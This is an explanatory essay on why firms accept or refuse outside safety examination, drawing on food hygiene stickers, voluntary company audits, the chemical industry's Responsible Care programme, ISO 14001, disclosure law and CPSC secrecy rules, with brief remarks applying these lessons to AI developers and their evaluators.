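In Wales and Northern Ireland, display hardly varied with the score. Even among the few outlets rated 0 to 2, 16 of 19 in Wales and 4 of 6 in Northern Ireland had a sticker up. In England, the best outlets disclose their scores and the worst don't, as the first step of unraveling predicts. If the later steps had followed, outlets rated 3 would also be displaying their scores to distinguish themselves from those rated 0, but most of them aren't.

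The reason may be that a missing sticker is ambiguous. In England, 30% of outlets show no sticker, but only 3% are rated 0 to 2, so low-rated outlets would be just a tenth of those without stickers even if none of them displayed one. Top-rated outlets were 68% of the English sample, which deliberately over-represented poor scorers, and about a fifth of these top-rated outlets had no sticker up. That makes them at least two in five of the outlets without stickers. On these figures, the average outlet without a sticker scores above 3.5. An outlet rated 3 is therefore better off not displaying its sticker, even if customers correctly estimate the average rating of outlets without one.

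If an outlet displays no rating in its window, the chance that it is rated 0 to 2 rises from 3% to 8 or 9%. That might prompt a customer to check the website, but it is hardly a reason to walk out.

Jovanovic and Verrecchia's explanation doesn't fit well for outlets that have a 5 and don't show it, because putting up a sticker costs almost nothing. The Food Standards Agency also ran a telephone survey that included 73 English businesses that admitted to having no sticker on view. Of these, 26% said they had nowhere suitable to put it, 18% said they had never received one, and 12% thought it wasn't relevant to their business. Some of these answers may be polite excuses, since 20% also said that a better rating would encourage them to display it. But where the answers are true, these outlets are like the unvisited restaurants in Dye's model. They are silent for reasons unrelated to hygiene,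 which makes it harder for customers to infer that an outlet without a sticker is dirty.

Welsh owners' behaviour online suggests that they would not display their ratings without a law, even if Welsh and English businesses differ in other ways. The law covers premises but not websites, and only 8% of Welsh outlets with a website showed their rating there, compared with 9% in England. On Facebook, the figures were 4% in Wales and 2% in England. Most of the Welsh outlets have good ratings and display them at the door, so they had no bad rating to hide online. Apparently most businesses don't volunteer even favourable information unless someone makes doing so a habit or a duty.

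The share of outlets in England displaying their hygiene ratings rose from 55% in 2017 to 72% in 2024. As more clean outlets display their ratings, customers have more reason to suspect those that don't, so unraveling could be happening slowly. The drop to 70% in 2025 was small enough to be chance.

English owners also seem to think that a mediocre score does more damage than silence. When asked for the lowest rating good enough to display, 47% said 5 and 42% said 4, and only 9% would have been content with a 3. These answers show only what owners expect customers to do, because nobody measured how much outlets lost in sales by not displaying their ratings.

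The scheme also does not fully meet the condition that firms can't display a false score. Because the main audit reaches so few badly rated outlets, the Food Standards Agency sent auditors to another 413 English outlets rated 0 to 2 in 2025. Seventy-one of them, or 18%, had a sticker up, and only one of those stickers was valid. Of the 71 stickers, 42% showed a 5 and 37% showed a 4. Old records suggest that most dated from an earlier inspection, when the outlet had done better. An owner can therefore mislead customers just by leaving an old sticker up. Across all English outlets with a sticker, 95% displayed the right rating, mainly because most outlets are good. Customers can generally trust a sticker, but the wrong ones are concentrated among outlets with low ratings.

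### Company audits, where silence did cost something

Credit rating agencies were much harder on silent firms than diners seem to be. In *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, Lennox and Pittman (2011) studied a British reform that let many small private companies stop having their accounts audited. According to *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, Lennox's article for Singapore's accountancy institute (ISCA), the sample was 5,139 companies that all had to be audited until the rules changed in 2004. In the first year that audits were optional, 3,440 companies (67%) kept the audit and 1,699 dropped it.

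The companies that kept the audit after the reform received better credit ratings, and those that dropped it received worse ones. The companies with better ratings had been audited both before and after the reform, so lenders had the same assurance about their accounts as before. The only new information was that these companies had chosen an audit they could have refused, which a compulsory audit could not have shown. The downgrades are harder to interpret, because dropping the audit both sent a bad signal and removed an outside check on the accounts.

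Several of the conditions for unraveling held unusually well here. Every company had been audited the year before, so none could claim that it had never had the chance. Audits were also fairly cheap. Companies that dropped the audit had paid an average of £4,270 in the last compulsory year, while those that kept it had paid £5,680. Lennox found that this difference remained after accounting for the size of the company and of its audit firm, and took this as a sign that the first group had wanted as little auditing as possible all along. The signal was also read by professionals. A rating agency compares thousands of companies, is likely to notice a missing audit, and advises lenders who will lose their own money if it is wrong. People choosing a restaurant don't make such systematic comparisons, and the neighbours of a chemical plant can't penalise it by withholding credit.

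Other accounting researchers who examined the same reform also found that companies with a voluntary audit had higher credit scores, even though they reported lower average profits. But they attributed this to the quality of the accounts. Companies that dropped the audit tended to report less conservatively, roughly meaning they were slower to recognise losses. On this account, the agencies were marking down less reliable figures, and the companies' silence itself mattered less. The researchers also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the two effects, because people may expect less from audits in general once the law stops requiring them. Credit scores also rose on average among larger private companies that still had to have an audit, so some of the upgrades could reflect a good year for the economy. Lennox and Pittman still found the upgrades after adjusting for economic conditions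 and for changes in each company's size and performance.

The disagreement matters less to a firm deciding whether to decline than to the researchers, because the firm's credit rating suffers either way. But it is important to anyone hoping to reproduce the result in safety oversight. If the agencies were reacting to poorer accounts, they needed accounts to read, and a firm that refuses a safety examination may publish nothing comparable.

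A penalty also has to be visible to a firm to influence its decisions. Earlier research had suggested that managers of small British companies saw no connection between having an audit and their company's credit score. This may partly explain why a third of the companies in Lennox and Pittman's sample gave up their audits as soon as they could.

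## Which firms join voluntary safety programmes

Lenders penalised companies that dropped their audits, whereas most voluntary safety programmes reward participating firms with a good reputation. Which firms want that reputation depends on what they must do to get it and whether they can lose it.

In an invented example, a trade association charges its members 2 a year and lets them display its badge. The badge is worth 1 a year to a firm the public already trusts and 5 to a firm with a bad reputation. If nobody checks members' safety, the distrusted firm gains 3 by joining and the trusted firm would lose 1, so only the distrusted firm joins.

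Now the association starts inspecting members and publicly expels those that fail, which costs them 8 in bad publicity. Outsiders take the badge more seriously, so it is worth 4 to a trusted firm that passes and 8 to a distrusted one. The trusted firm fails 5% of the time. The distrusted firm, which deserves its reputation, fails half the time. Their expected gains from joining are:

- trusted firm: 0.95 × 4 − 2 − 0.05 × 8 = 1.4
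- distrusted firm: 0.5 × 8 − 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −2

Now only the trusted firm joins. The badge has become credible, but the association has lost the distrusted firm, where its inspectors would have found the most problems.

Few associations run strict programmes. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) explains that American antitrust law stops competitors from jointly boycotting a firm, that fines would probably worry the antitrust authorities too, and that a member can escape any punishment by resigning. Lax programmes also create moral hazard, because a firm has less reason to improve once membership protects it from criticism.

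Dirty firms can have a good reason to join. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that poor performers have the most to learn from a programme that spreads good practice, because they haven't yet made the easy improvements. Poor performers also have the most use for membership as a kind of insurance, since a member that has an accident can argue that it followed accepted industry practice. Both motives attract the same firms, so a membership list can't show which motive led a firm to join, though its record after joining might.

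### Responsible Care and its promises

The programme that researchers have studied most closely began after a 1984 chemical release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's own polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a company could do little on its own to restore its reputation.

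In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The association's members, about 180 firms that produced most of the industry's output, accepted ten principles and six codes. The codes contained over 100 management practices on pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, customers' handling of chemicals and relations with neighbours.

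The codes required firms to have certain procedures but did not set the results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but set no minimum size for them. According to King and Lenox, a firm could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each member assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the firm had to check it. Nash reports that at first only a consultant hired to add up the figures knew how any individual member was doing. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never done so.

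The association later put more pressure on its members. In 1996 it gave them until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and began reporting lagging members to a committee of its board. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on some measures and circulate the ranking among them. By July of that year, about half had accepted the optional verification visits. Each firm owned the report on its visit and decided who could see it.

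### Who joined

King and Lenox compared members with other American chemical makers from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large and owned about a third of the plants.

The pollution figures came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants report their own emissions. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated the normal emissions for a plant of each size in each branch of the industry, and scored each plant on how far it was above or below that level. A firm therefore got a bad score if its plants polluted more than similar plants did, but not for being in a dirty line of business, which King and Lenox measured separately.

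In 1990, larger firms were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, as were firms in dirtier branches of the industry, firms that concentrated on chemicals, and firms whose names or brands business students recognised. Firms that scored worse than their competitors on how they ran their plants were also slightly more likely to be members. The correlation with membership was 0.08 for a firm's own conduct, compared with 0.27 for the dirtiness of its branch, 0.27 for name recognition and 0.30 for size.

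The higher emissions recorded for members may be partly a measurement error. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms. Members may also have needed fewer workers for the same output, which would make their emissions look high for their size because the researchers measured a plant's size by its workforce.

Also, many of these firms may not have chosen the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that 89% of the member-owned plants in their data, counting each plant once a year, belonged to firms that had already been in the association in 1988 and 1989. Those firms had joined a body that lobbied for them, and it later made Responsible Care a duty of membership. Leaving would have meant giving up the lobbying, and might have looked bad to customers and regulators.

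The firms that joined after 1990 are better evidence of sorting because they knew what membership involved. King and Lenox found that these firms, too, had worse scores than the firms that stayed out. But so did the firms that left, and there was no sign that dirty firms rushed to join the association or that clean firms left to protect their reputations.

### Whether members cleaned up

If dirty firms had joined to learn, their emissions should have fallen faster than other firms'. In King and Lenox's main comparison, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members' from 1990 to 1996, by about a ninth of the typical year-to-year variation in a firm's improvement. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each firm with itself over time. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it had little chance of detecting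 a difference.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped mainly by turning public attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's effect.

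Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the effect of the kind of firm that joins. They also had better data on plant size, with yearly employee counts for 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. King and Lenox had estimated plant size in earlier years partly from plants' own reports of changes in output, which were unreliable. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

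The researchers' method relies on the fact that a firm joins with all its plants at once. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care would require fewer further changes, so Dow is more likely to be a member. Its Louisiana plant is then also more likely to be covered by membership, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The researchers used such differences between firms to estimate the effect of membership on a plant's pollution. For firms with only one plant, they used other predictors of membership, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before the programme began.

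Without this correction, members' plants emitted about 24% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than comparable plants. With it, the difference fell to 5% (margin of error −2% to 12%), so most of the apparent harm came from which firms belonged to the programme. In a few versions of the analysis, membership raised pollution per employee by 7 to 9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting it by 6% a year.

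The version that the same researchers published in 2013 reports a worse result. It covers 3,278 plants and estimates that membership increased pollution by 15.9%, and pollution per employee by 15.1%. Both versions report that members did not cut their pollution relative to other firms, which fits King and Lenox's results. The finding that membership made pollution worse is less certain, because its size, and even its statistical significance, changes with the sample and the method.

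The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't make its Louisiana plant cleaner, which seems doubtful for a company with its own engineers. Firms that belonged to the association before 1989 may also have differed from others in ways that affected their later pollution. The researchers' statistical tests showed no sign of either problem but can't rule them out.

In the working paper, membership raised pollution most at plants that were already fairly clean, while some of the dirtiest plants seem to have improved. This is consistent with dirty plants learning from the others and clean ones using membership as a substitute for further effort. The improvements were rare, however. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that if the 884 plants outside the programme in 1999 had joined and responded as members did, pollution per employee would clearly have risen at 377 of them and clearly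 fallen at 17. Recruiting the firms that stayed out would therefore have done little to reduce pollution.

### Accidents may be different

Responsible Care began because of an accident, and a plant's pollution is an imperfect guide to whether it will have one. A factory can emit steadily within its permit and be well protected against an explosion, or emit little and be poorly protected. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that plant managers may have prioritised the process safety code.

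In a separate study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and again corrected for which firms joined. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, say firms must report accidents to the federal workplace safety agency if they kill at least one person or put three in hospital. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic count the 2013 study among those in which self-regulation improved members' performance.

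So the same programme, without inspectors, may have reduced members' explosions but not their routine emissions. One possible reason is that an explosion wrecks a firm's own plant, while routine emissions mostly affect its neighbours, so a firm that receives good advice on both has more reason to act on the advice about explosions.

### Adding outside certifiers

By 2002 laws had caught up with much of the Responsible Care programme. Only 25% of it still went beyond what regulations required, down from 87% in 1988, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. In 1999 Ford and General Motors also told their direct suppliers to get certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its environmental impact. The chemical association argued that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford insisted on an independent audit. King writes for the Tuck School of Business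 that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

The association announced mandatory certification in 2002 and launched it in 2005. Accredited auditing firms had to visit each member's headquarters and some of its plants by the end of 2007, and members had to renew the certificate every three years. A preliminary draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), compared 409 members' plants with 526 others between 1996 and 2010.

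In the simplest comparison, the gap between members and non-members shrank by 58,000 pounds of emissions per plant after certification began. But members started with much higher emissions, so the gap would have shrunk even if every plant had cut its emissions by the same percentage. In percentage terms, members' emissions fell no faster than non-members'. There were hints of improvement in 2009 and 2010, but those years followed a financial crisis that disrupted output throughout the industry. The published study of 821 plants, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions.

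Certification doesn't seem to have reduced accidents either. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms over the same years and found no significant change in the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

These results are disappointing for anyone who hoped outside auditors would fix the programme, but the auditors checked only that a firm had a system for setting environmental and safety goals and tracking its progress. They set no limit on emissions, so a firm with high emissions could pass if its system was well documented.

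The studies also provide little evidence on whether certification drove bad firms away, as expulsion did in the invented example. In their draft, Vidovic and colleagues kept only plants whose membership status never changed during the study period. This makes the estimate of the effect on emissions cleaner, but it excludes any firm that resigned to avoid the auditors. An appendix by Li and colleagues (2017) shows that, over the years they studied, publicly listed firms, firms with several plants and firms with higher total emissions were still more likely to be members. Total emissions partly reflect size, so this does not show that members ran their plants worse.

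### ISO 14001, where firms chose the auditor

Firms that seek ISO 14001 certification volunteer for an outside audit, and the evidence on them is more encouraging. Vidovic and colleagues reviewed this research and singled out Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) as the most systematic studies. Both found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. However, a 2005 study by King and others found that certification had a weak negative effect on improvement, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study of Quebec paper mills in which certified mills polluted more than comparable ones.

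The new Responsible Care certificate was modelled on ISO 14001, yet only ISO 14001 appears to have reduced emissions. Differences in method could explain this, as could firms' reasons for being audited. A firm that applies for ISO 14001 wants the audit or has a customer that does, whereas Responsible Care made the audit a new condition of a membership that firms already held. Two of the studies that Vidovic and colleagues reviewed suggest that ISO 14001 attracted environmental leaders first, since early adopters performed better than later ones. If firms' reasons for being audited explain the difference, results from firms that volunteered for an audit overstate the effect it would have on firms that did not.

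### Programmes that did expel members

In 2002, Nash compared Responsible Care with the codes of three other American trade associations. The table lists them alongside ISO 14001. Where the last column does not give an effect, Nash cited no study of the programme's effect on emissions.

| Programme | Outside checks | Sanctions | Who joined | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Optional visits | Peer pressure; no expulsions | Larger, better-known and somewhat dirtier firms | No cut in pollution; possibly fewer accidents |
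| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Mandatory certification | Loss of membership, in principle | Listed firms with several plants and high total emissions | No discernible change in emissions or accidents |
| Chemical distributors' code | Mandatory from the mid-1990s | Suspension and expulsion, both used | All association members, as a condition of membership | None cited |
| Forestry and paper code | Optional | Expulsion possible | All association members, as a condition of membership | None cited |
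| Textile code | None | None | About a third of members, mostly suppliers of clothing brands | None cited |
| ISO 14001 | Mandatory | No certificate without an audit | Environmental leaders first | Larger cuts in the two most systematic studies; mixed elsewhere |

The nuclear industry has a tougher scheme. After the Three Mile Island accident, American reactor operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which assesses its members' plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute has twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They also cite research that credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But nearly every operator belongs to it, so there are few non-members for comparison, and the regulator's power means that the scheme is not fully voluntary.

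The chemical distributors are a more useful example because their strictness came from business partners. Chemical makers in Responsible Care had to oversee the firms that stored and transported their products. Nash describes an earlier study of 16 mid-sized members, in which some had changed little inside their own plants but all had set up audits of their carriers' safety. The makers' contracts let them inspect distributors freely, even though for 15 years their own association did not require the makers to admit an inspector themselves.

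A chemical distributor might face a different audit from every supplier. The distributors' association decided that one common audit would be less trouble, and from 1998 it required members to admit an outside auditor every three years. A distributor that refused this audit could face more inspections or lose the right to sell a manufacturer's chemicals.

The audit checked whether a distributor had the right procedures. Some manufacturers wanted to know more, and a group of 18 paid for a second, optional inspection of distributors that handled especially hazardous chemicals. For example, the audit would confirm that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading trucks, while the inspection would describe how workers actually unloaded them. The distributor paid no fee for the inspection and had an obvious reason to agree to it if it wanted the manufacturers' business.

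Even so, the association expelled nine distributors for refusing the on-site audit. It had already expelled three in 1995 for declining to send their written environmental policies to an outside reviewer. These twelve firms are more direct evidence of who refuses outside review than the thousands of plants in the Responsible Care studies, where most firms were deciding whether to belong to a trade association. Only three of the more than 120 distributors audited by April 2000 had to be checked again, which could mean that the worst firms had left or that the audit was easy to pass. The association would not name the firms it expelled, so it is hard to compare their safety records with those of the firms that accepted the audit.

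## Why firms avoid findings that can be used against them

In the adoption inequality, L is the cost of a finding. Part of that cost is for repairs, and much of the rest comes from what other people can do with the finding.

A written finding can be used as evidence against the firm. Companies that audit their own environmental compliance worry about this even when their employees do the work. According to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), discovering a violation may prompt a disgruntled employee to report it, courts can make even loyal employees testify, and outsiders may be able to inspect the documents and computer files. An outside examiner adds another set of files, kept by people the firm does not direct.

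A finding can also create legal duties, because many duties depend on what a person or firm knows. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) notes that American courts expect home sellers who know about termites or radon to tell the buyer. A seller who never had the house inspected has nothing to disclose. Manufacturers of consumer goods must tell the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) if a product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury. The commission can then force a recall, according to *Delay and Secrecy*, a report by Gregg (2019) for the consumer group Public Citizen.

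Rivals may want the finding too. A firm that can show that a competitor's product breaks a safety standard may get the product blocked from sale. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) notes that this gives firms a reason to test each other's goods. An examiner's report could give a rival the evidence without the need for its own tests.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

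Requiring firms to publish whatever they find may lead them to look less. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that sellers who can test their products at no cost will test and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may choose not to test if it is mandatory.

In an invented example, buyers would pay 100 for a heater they knew to be safe and 40 for one they knew to be defective, because a defective heater does its owner 60 worth of harm on average. One design in five is defective, so buyers would pay 88 for an untested heater. A test costs the maker 2 per heater and always finds the defect. Buyers can't tell whether a repair has worked, so they would still pay only 40 for a repaired heater. The example initially assumes that makers owe no compensation for harm.

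Suppose makers must reveal their test results. Buyers then know that a maker that reports no results hasn't tested, and they pay 88 for its product. A maker that tests has an 80% chance of getting 100 and a 20% chance of getting 40, which also averages 88. The test costs 2, so the maker would earn an average of 86 by testing and therefore doesn't test.

Now suppose makers may keep results to themselves, and that the test costs 2 for half of them and 30 for the others, who skip it. Of every 100 makers, 40 test their heaters and announce that they are safe. The other 60 stay silent. Ten of these tested and found a defect, and 50 didn't test, of which 10 also have defective heaters. A third of the silent makers' heaters are defective, and buyers pay 80 for them. A maker with a cheap test earns an average of 94 by testing and 80 by not testing, so it tests. But if it finds a defect, it says nothing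 and sells the heater anyway, so the extra testing prevents no injuries.

Finally, suppose makers must compensate every injured owner in full, whether or not they tested the heater. Buyers stop worrying about defects and pay 100. An untested heater costs its maker an expected 12 in compensation. A maker that tests spends 2 on testing and, if a repair costs 10, an expected 2 on repairs. It therefore earns 96 by testing and 88 by not testing.

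| Rule (makers with a cheap test) | Earns if it tests | Earns if it doesn't | Tests? | Expected harm per heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must disclose, no liability | 86 | 88 | No | 12 |
| May stay silent, no liability | 94 | 80 | Yes | 12 |
| Liable for all harm, tested or not | 96 | 88 | Yes | 0 |

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) develops a general version of this argument. When disclosure is voluntary, firms with bad news can hide among firms that have nothing to disclose, as with the uninspected restaurants earlier. Firms have more reason to test when they can suppress bad results. Buyers' suspicion of silent firms also encourages testing, because it hurts firms that never tested. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gets bad news to buyers, but voluntary disclosure leads to more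 tests and therefore more good news, which steers buyers towards safe products.

Polinsky and Shavell find that the disclosure rule doesn't matter when firms are strictly liable, meaning that they pay for harm however careful they were, because buyers expect compensation either way. Firms still gain from knowing their risk, which they use in the model to set prices. The repairs in the heater example are not part of the model. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care in manufacturing owes nothing, so the incentive to avoid testing returns. A court could remove that incentive by treating a failure to test as carelessness, but the model's standard of care doesn't cover testing.

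Liability also has to cover harm to people other than the buyer. In the heater example, buyers are the ones who get hurt, so a duty to disclose at least leaves them cautious about untested heaters. If the victims are strangers, buyers may pay full price for an untested product, and if those victims can't sue, the firm has little reason to look for defects.

### When the seller already suspects something

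Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that requiring sellers to disclose information is socially desirable because they otherwise have too much incentive to gather it. Some of the testing in the heater example is wasteful in this sense, since makers pay for it to escape suspicion and it leads to no repairs.

That conclusion depends on sellers and buyers starting with the same information. Bar-Gill and Porat consider a homeowner who, after ten years in a house, suspects that underground water is damaging the foundations. A surveyor could settle the question, and early repairs might save money. But if the owner must show the survey to buyers, she may prefer to go without one and let them assume that her house is like any other. Owners who are confident about their houses order surveys to distinguish their houses from others, although they have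 little to repair.

The same thing happens with the heaters. Under a duty to disclose, a maker that privately estimates a 5% chance of a defect would expect to earn 95 by testing, more than the 88 it gets for an untested heater. A maker that privately estimates a 40% chance would expect only 74. As confident makers test, buyers will pay less for untested heaters, so a few more makers will test, but those with the highest estimates will still have the most to lose by testing. This reverse selection on gains arises even though the law treats every maker alike.

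Letting sellers stay silent leads to more surveys, but sellers withhold the unfavorable ones. Bar-Gill and Porat therefore propose an intermediate rule under which the seller reveals the survey only after the contract is signed. The price is fixed by then, so the seller is less afraid to look for defects, and the buyer still learns what to repair. The rule is poorly suited to products that injure people soon after sale.

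Heavier penalties for hiding results may not help either. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modelled sellers who owe damages if they withhold what they know. In the model, sellers disclosed less often when the damages or the chance of getting caught increased. One likely reason is that buyers who can expect damages will pay more to a seller who discloses nothing.

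### Legal protection for firms that audit themselves

Lawmakers can make findings less dangerous to the firm, as many US states have done for environmental audits. A privilege law lets a company keep its audit report out of court, while an immunity law reduces or waives the penalty for violations that the company finds and reports. According to Innes's *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, the rewards for reporting vary widely between states, and some states promise only modest reductions in sanctions.

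Both kinds of law reduce L, but privilege has a particular drawback. If a company would have audited itself anyway, the law only deprives injured neighbours of evidence. If the company would otherwise not have audited, the neighbours lose nothing, since the report would never have existed, and they gain if the company fixes what it finds. Whether privilege is worthwhile depends on how many additional audits it brings about, and a count of audits done under the law can't show that. (Proposals to limit the liability of AI developers that accept oversight raise the same question.)

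Under an audit policy launched in 1995, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives fines for companies that find a violation through their own monitoring, report it within 21 days and correct it, usually within 60. It also loosely assures them that it won't recommend criminal prosecution. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations between 1997 and 2003 (Toffel and Short, 2008, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*). Some had failed to install required pollution controls, while others had only missed paperwork.

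The policy excludes repeat violations and violations that caused serious harm or might have posed an imminent and substantial danger. These exclusions stop polluters from avoiding punishment just by confessing, but the protection is therefore weakest for the companies with the most to fear from an audit.

Toffel and Short asked whether facilities that reported their own violations then had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as leaks, spills and ruptured tanks. On average they did, and regulators also inspected them less. But when Toffel and Short separated facilities by past compliance, they found strong evidence of both changes only at those with clean records. So the programme seems to have made good facilities somewhat better and done little at the worse ones, where improvement would probably have mattered more. The published version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011)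 reports that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance.

Other researchers studied hazardous waste producers in Michigan and found that auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance with waste rules. The results may differ because the studies covered different kinds of pollution and different periods.

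It is also unclear what led companies to report themselves. Researchers who tested whether it was fear of getting caught found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions made companies more likely to use the policy. Companies also couldn't be sure how the agency would react. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others.

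### Secrecy at the Consumer Product Safety Commission

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act protects firms by delaying publicity. Before the Consumer Product Safety Commission publicly names a product or its maker, it must normally send the company a summary of the planned release and allow 15 days for a response. If the company objects, the commission can still publish after giving another five days' notice, during which the company can ask a court to block the release.

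In The Regulatory Review's *Trust & Verify*, Nancy Nord, then a member of the commission, and her counsel Nathan Cardon argue that section 6(b) brings in more information. Companies must report serious hazards, but they can choose whether to report problems below the legal threshold. Nord and Cardon argue that companies are more likely to report these problems if they don't expect to read about them in the next day's newspaper. As evidence, they cite one manufacturer that said it made ten reports for every one that led to a recall. That company evidently reports many minor problems, but the figure doesn't show how many it would report without section 6(b).

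Gregg argues that the rule costs lives, and his main example is the Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play, a sloping bed for infants. In May 2018 the commission warned parents about "inclined sleep products" and said it knew of infant deaths, but did not name a brand. Few parents would have recognised the term. The name came out because commission staff accidentally sent unredacted data to the magazine *Consumer Reports*, which found that the commission knew of at least 19 deaths linked to the Rock 'n Play. The commission and Fisher-Price named the product the day before the magazine published its article in April 2019. Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million of the beds four days after the article appeared.

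Gregg infers that section 6(b) kept the name out of the 2018 warning, which is plausible but not certain. Nord and Cardon point out that the commission can skip the waiting periods if it publishes a finding that public health or safety requires doing so. Some of the delay may therefore have come from the commission's caution, though the risk of lawsuits under the rule would encourage such caution.

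The rule also creates a lot of work and leads to very few corrections. In 2014 the commission sent companies 6,639 notices and told companies 203 times that it was overruling their claims of inaccuracy. Companies that went to court mostly lost. One toy maker tried to stop a press release about a choking hazard after four infants had choked to death on similar toys, but the judge found the release fair and accurate.

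The two sides are partly talking about different reports. Nord and Cardon's argument concerns minor problems that companies don't have to report. Companies are much more likely to be legally required to report deaths linked to a product, so secrecy in those cases delays the warning and brings the agency little extra information. A narrower rule could protect only the optional reports. Nobody in this dispute has counted how many of those would disappear without protection. Congress shortened the notice period from 30 days to 15 in 2008, so comparing the number of optional reports before and after might give a rough answer.

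### Trade secrets and pretexts

A firm can also have a good reason to keep outsiders away from a safe product. An examiner may see a formula, a production method or an unreleased design that a competitor could copy. This loss can occur whether or not the examiner finds a defect, so in the adoption inequality it belongs with the fee c. It lowers every firm's private gain by the same amount if their secrets are equally valuable. In the earlier example with λ at 0.1, the low-risk firm gained 1.8 from oversight, so it too would decline if the examination put secrets worth 2 at risk. A refusal made to protect trade secrets is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the product is.

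Firms that fear a bad result have an obvious reason to cite trade secrets. The best way to tell whether secrecy is a firm's real concern is to offer protection for the secrets and see whether it still refuses. The examiner could work on the firm's premises, take no copies, agree not to work for competitors and let the firm remove technical details from the report. A firm worried about copying should find most of this acceptable. If it still objects to publishing a bare conclusion, such as that the product failed a fire test, it is probably worried about the conclusion. Disputes between AI companies and their evaluators over publication can also depend on whether the company is worried about its secrets or about the conclusion.

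It also helps to ask who has already seen the material. A firm that shows a process to suppliers and prospective investors under a confidentiality agreement needs to explain why a safety examiner can't sign one. It may have a good reason, such as the examiner also working for a rival or the risk that details of a security flaw would help attackers. An objection the firm first raises after a bad preliminary result deserves less trust than one it raised before the work began.

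Section 6(b) adds little protection for trade secrets. As Gregg notes, American freedom of information law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, so the additional restrictions mainly protect reputations. In one of the lawsuits he describes, a chemical company tried to stop the commission from releasing documents because the public might confuse its product with a banned type of foam insulation. The judge ruled that this was no reason to withhold them.

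## What managers and founders lose

The chief executive usually decides whether to let an outside examiner into a company, sometimes together with the board of directors. The owners rarely make this decision, and an examination that benefits them can still lead to an executive losing their job.

In the earlier worked example, with λ at 0.4 and a sales premium of 3, oversight benefits the owners of all three firms, and the high-risk firm's owners most. Suppose, though, that a chief executive who owns 2% of the firm makes the decision. The job is worth 5 to the executive, and if the examiner finds a serious defect, there is a 50% chance that the board dismisses the executive. The executive therefore expects to lose 5 × 0.5 × pd.

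| Firm | Owners' gain | Executive's 2% share | Expected loss from dismissal | Executive's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 2.1 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Medium-risk | 2.5 | 0.050 | 0.125 | −0.075 |
| High-risk | 3.5 | 0.070 | 0.375 | −0.305 |

Only the low-risk firm's executive accepts. This is reverse selection on gains again, but this time the owners also lose. A founder who owned 30% of the high-risk firm would receive 1.05 of its gain and accept, unless they valued staying in charge at more than 14.

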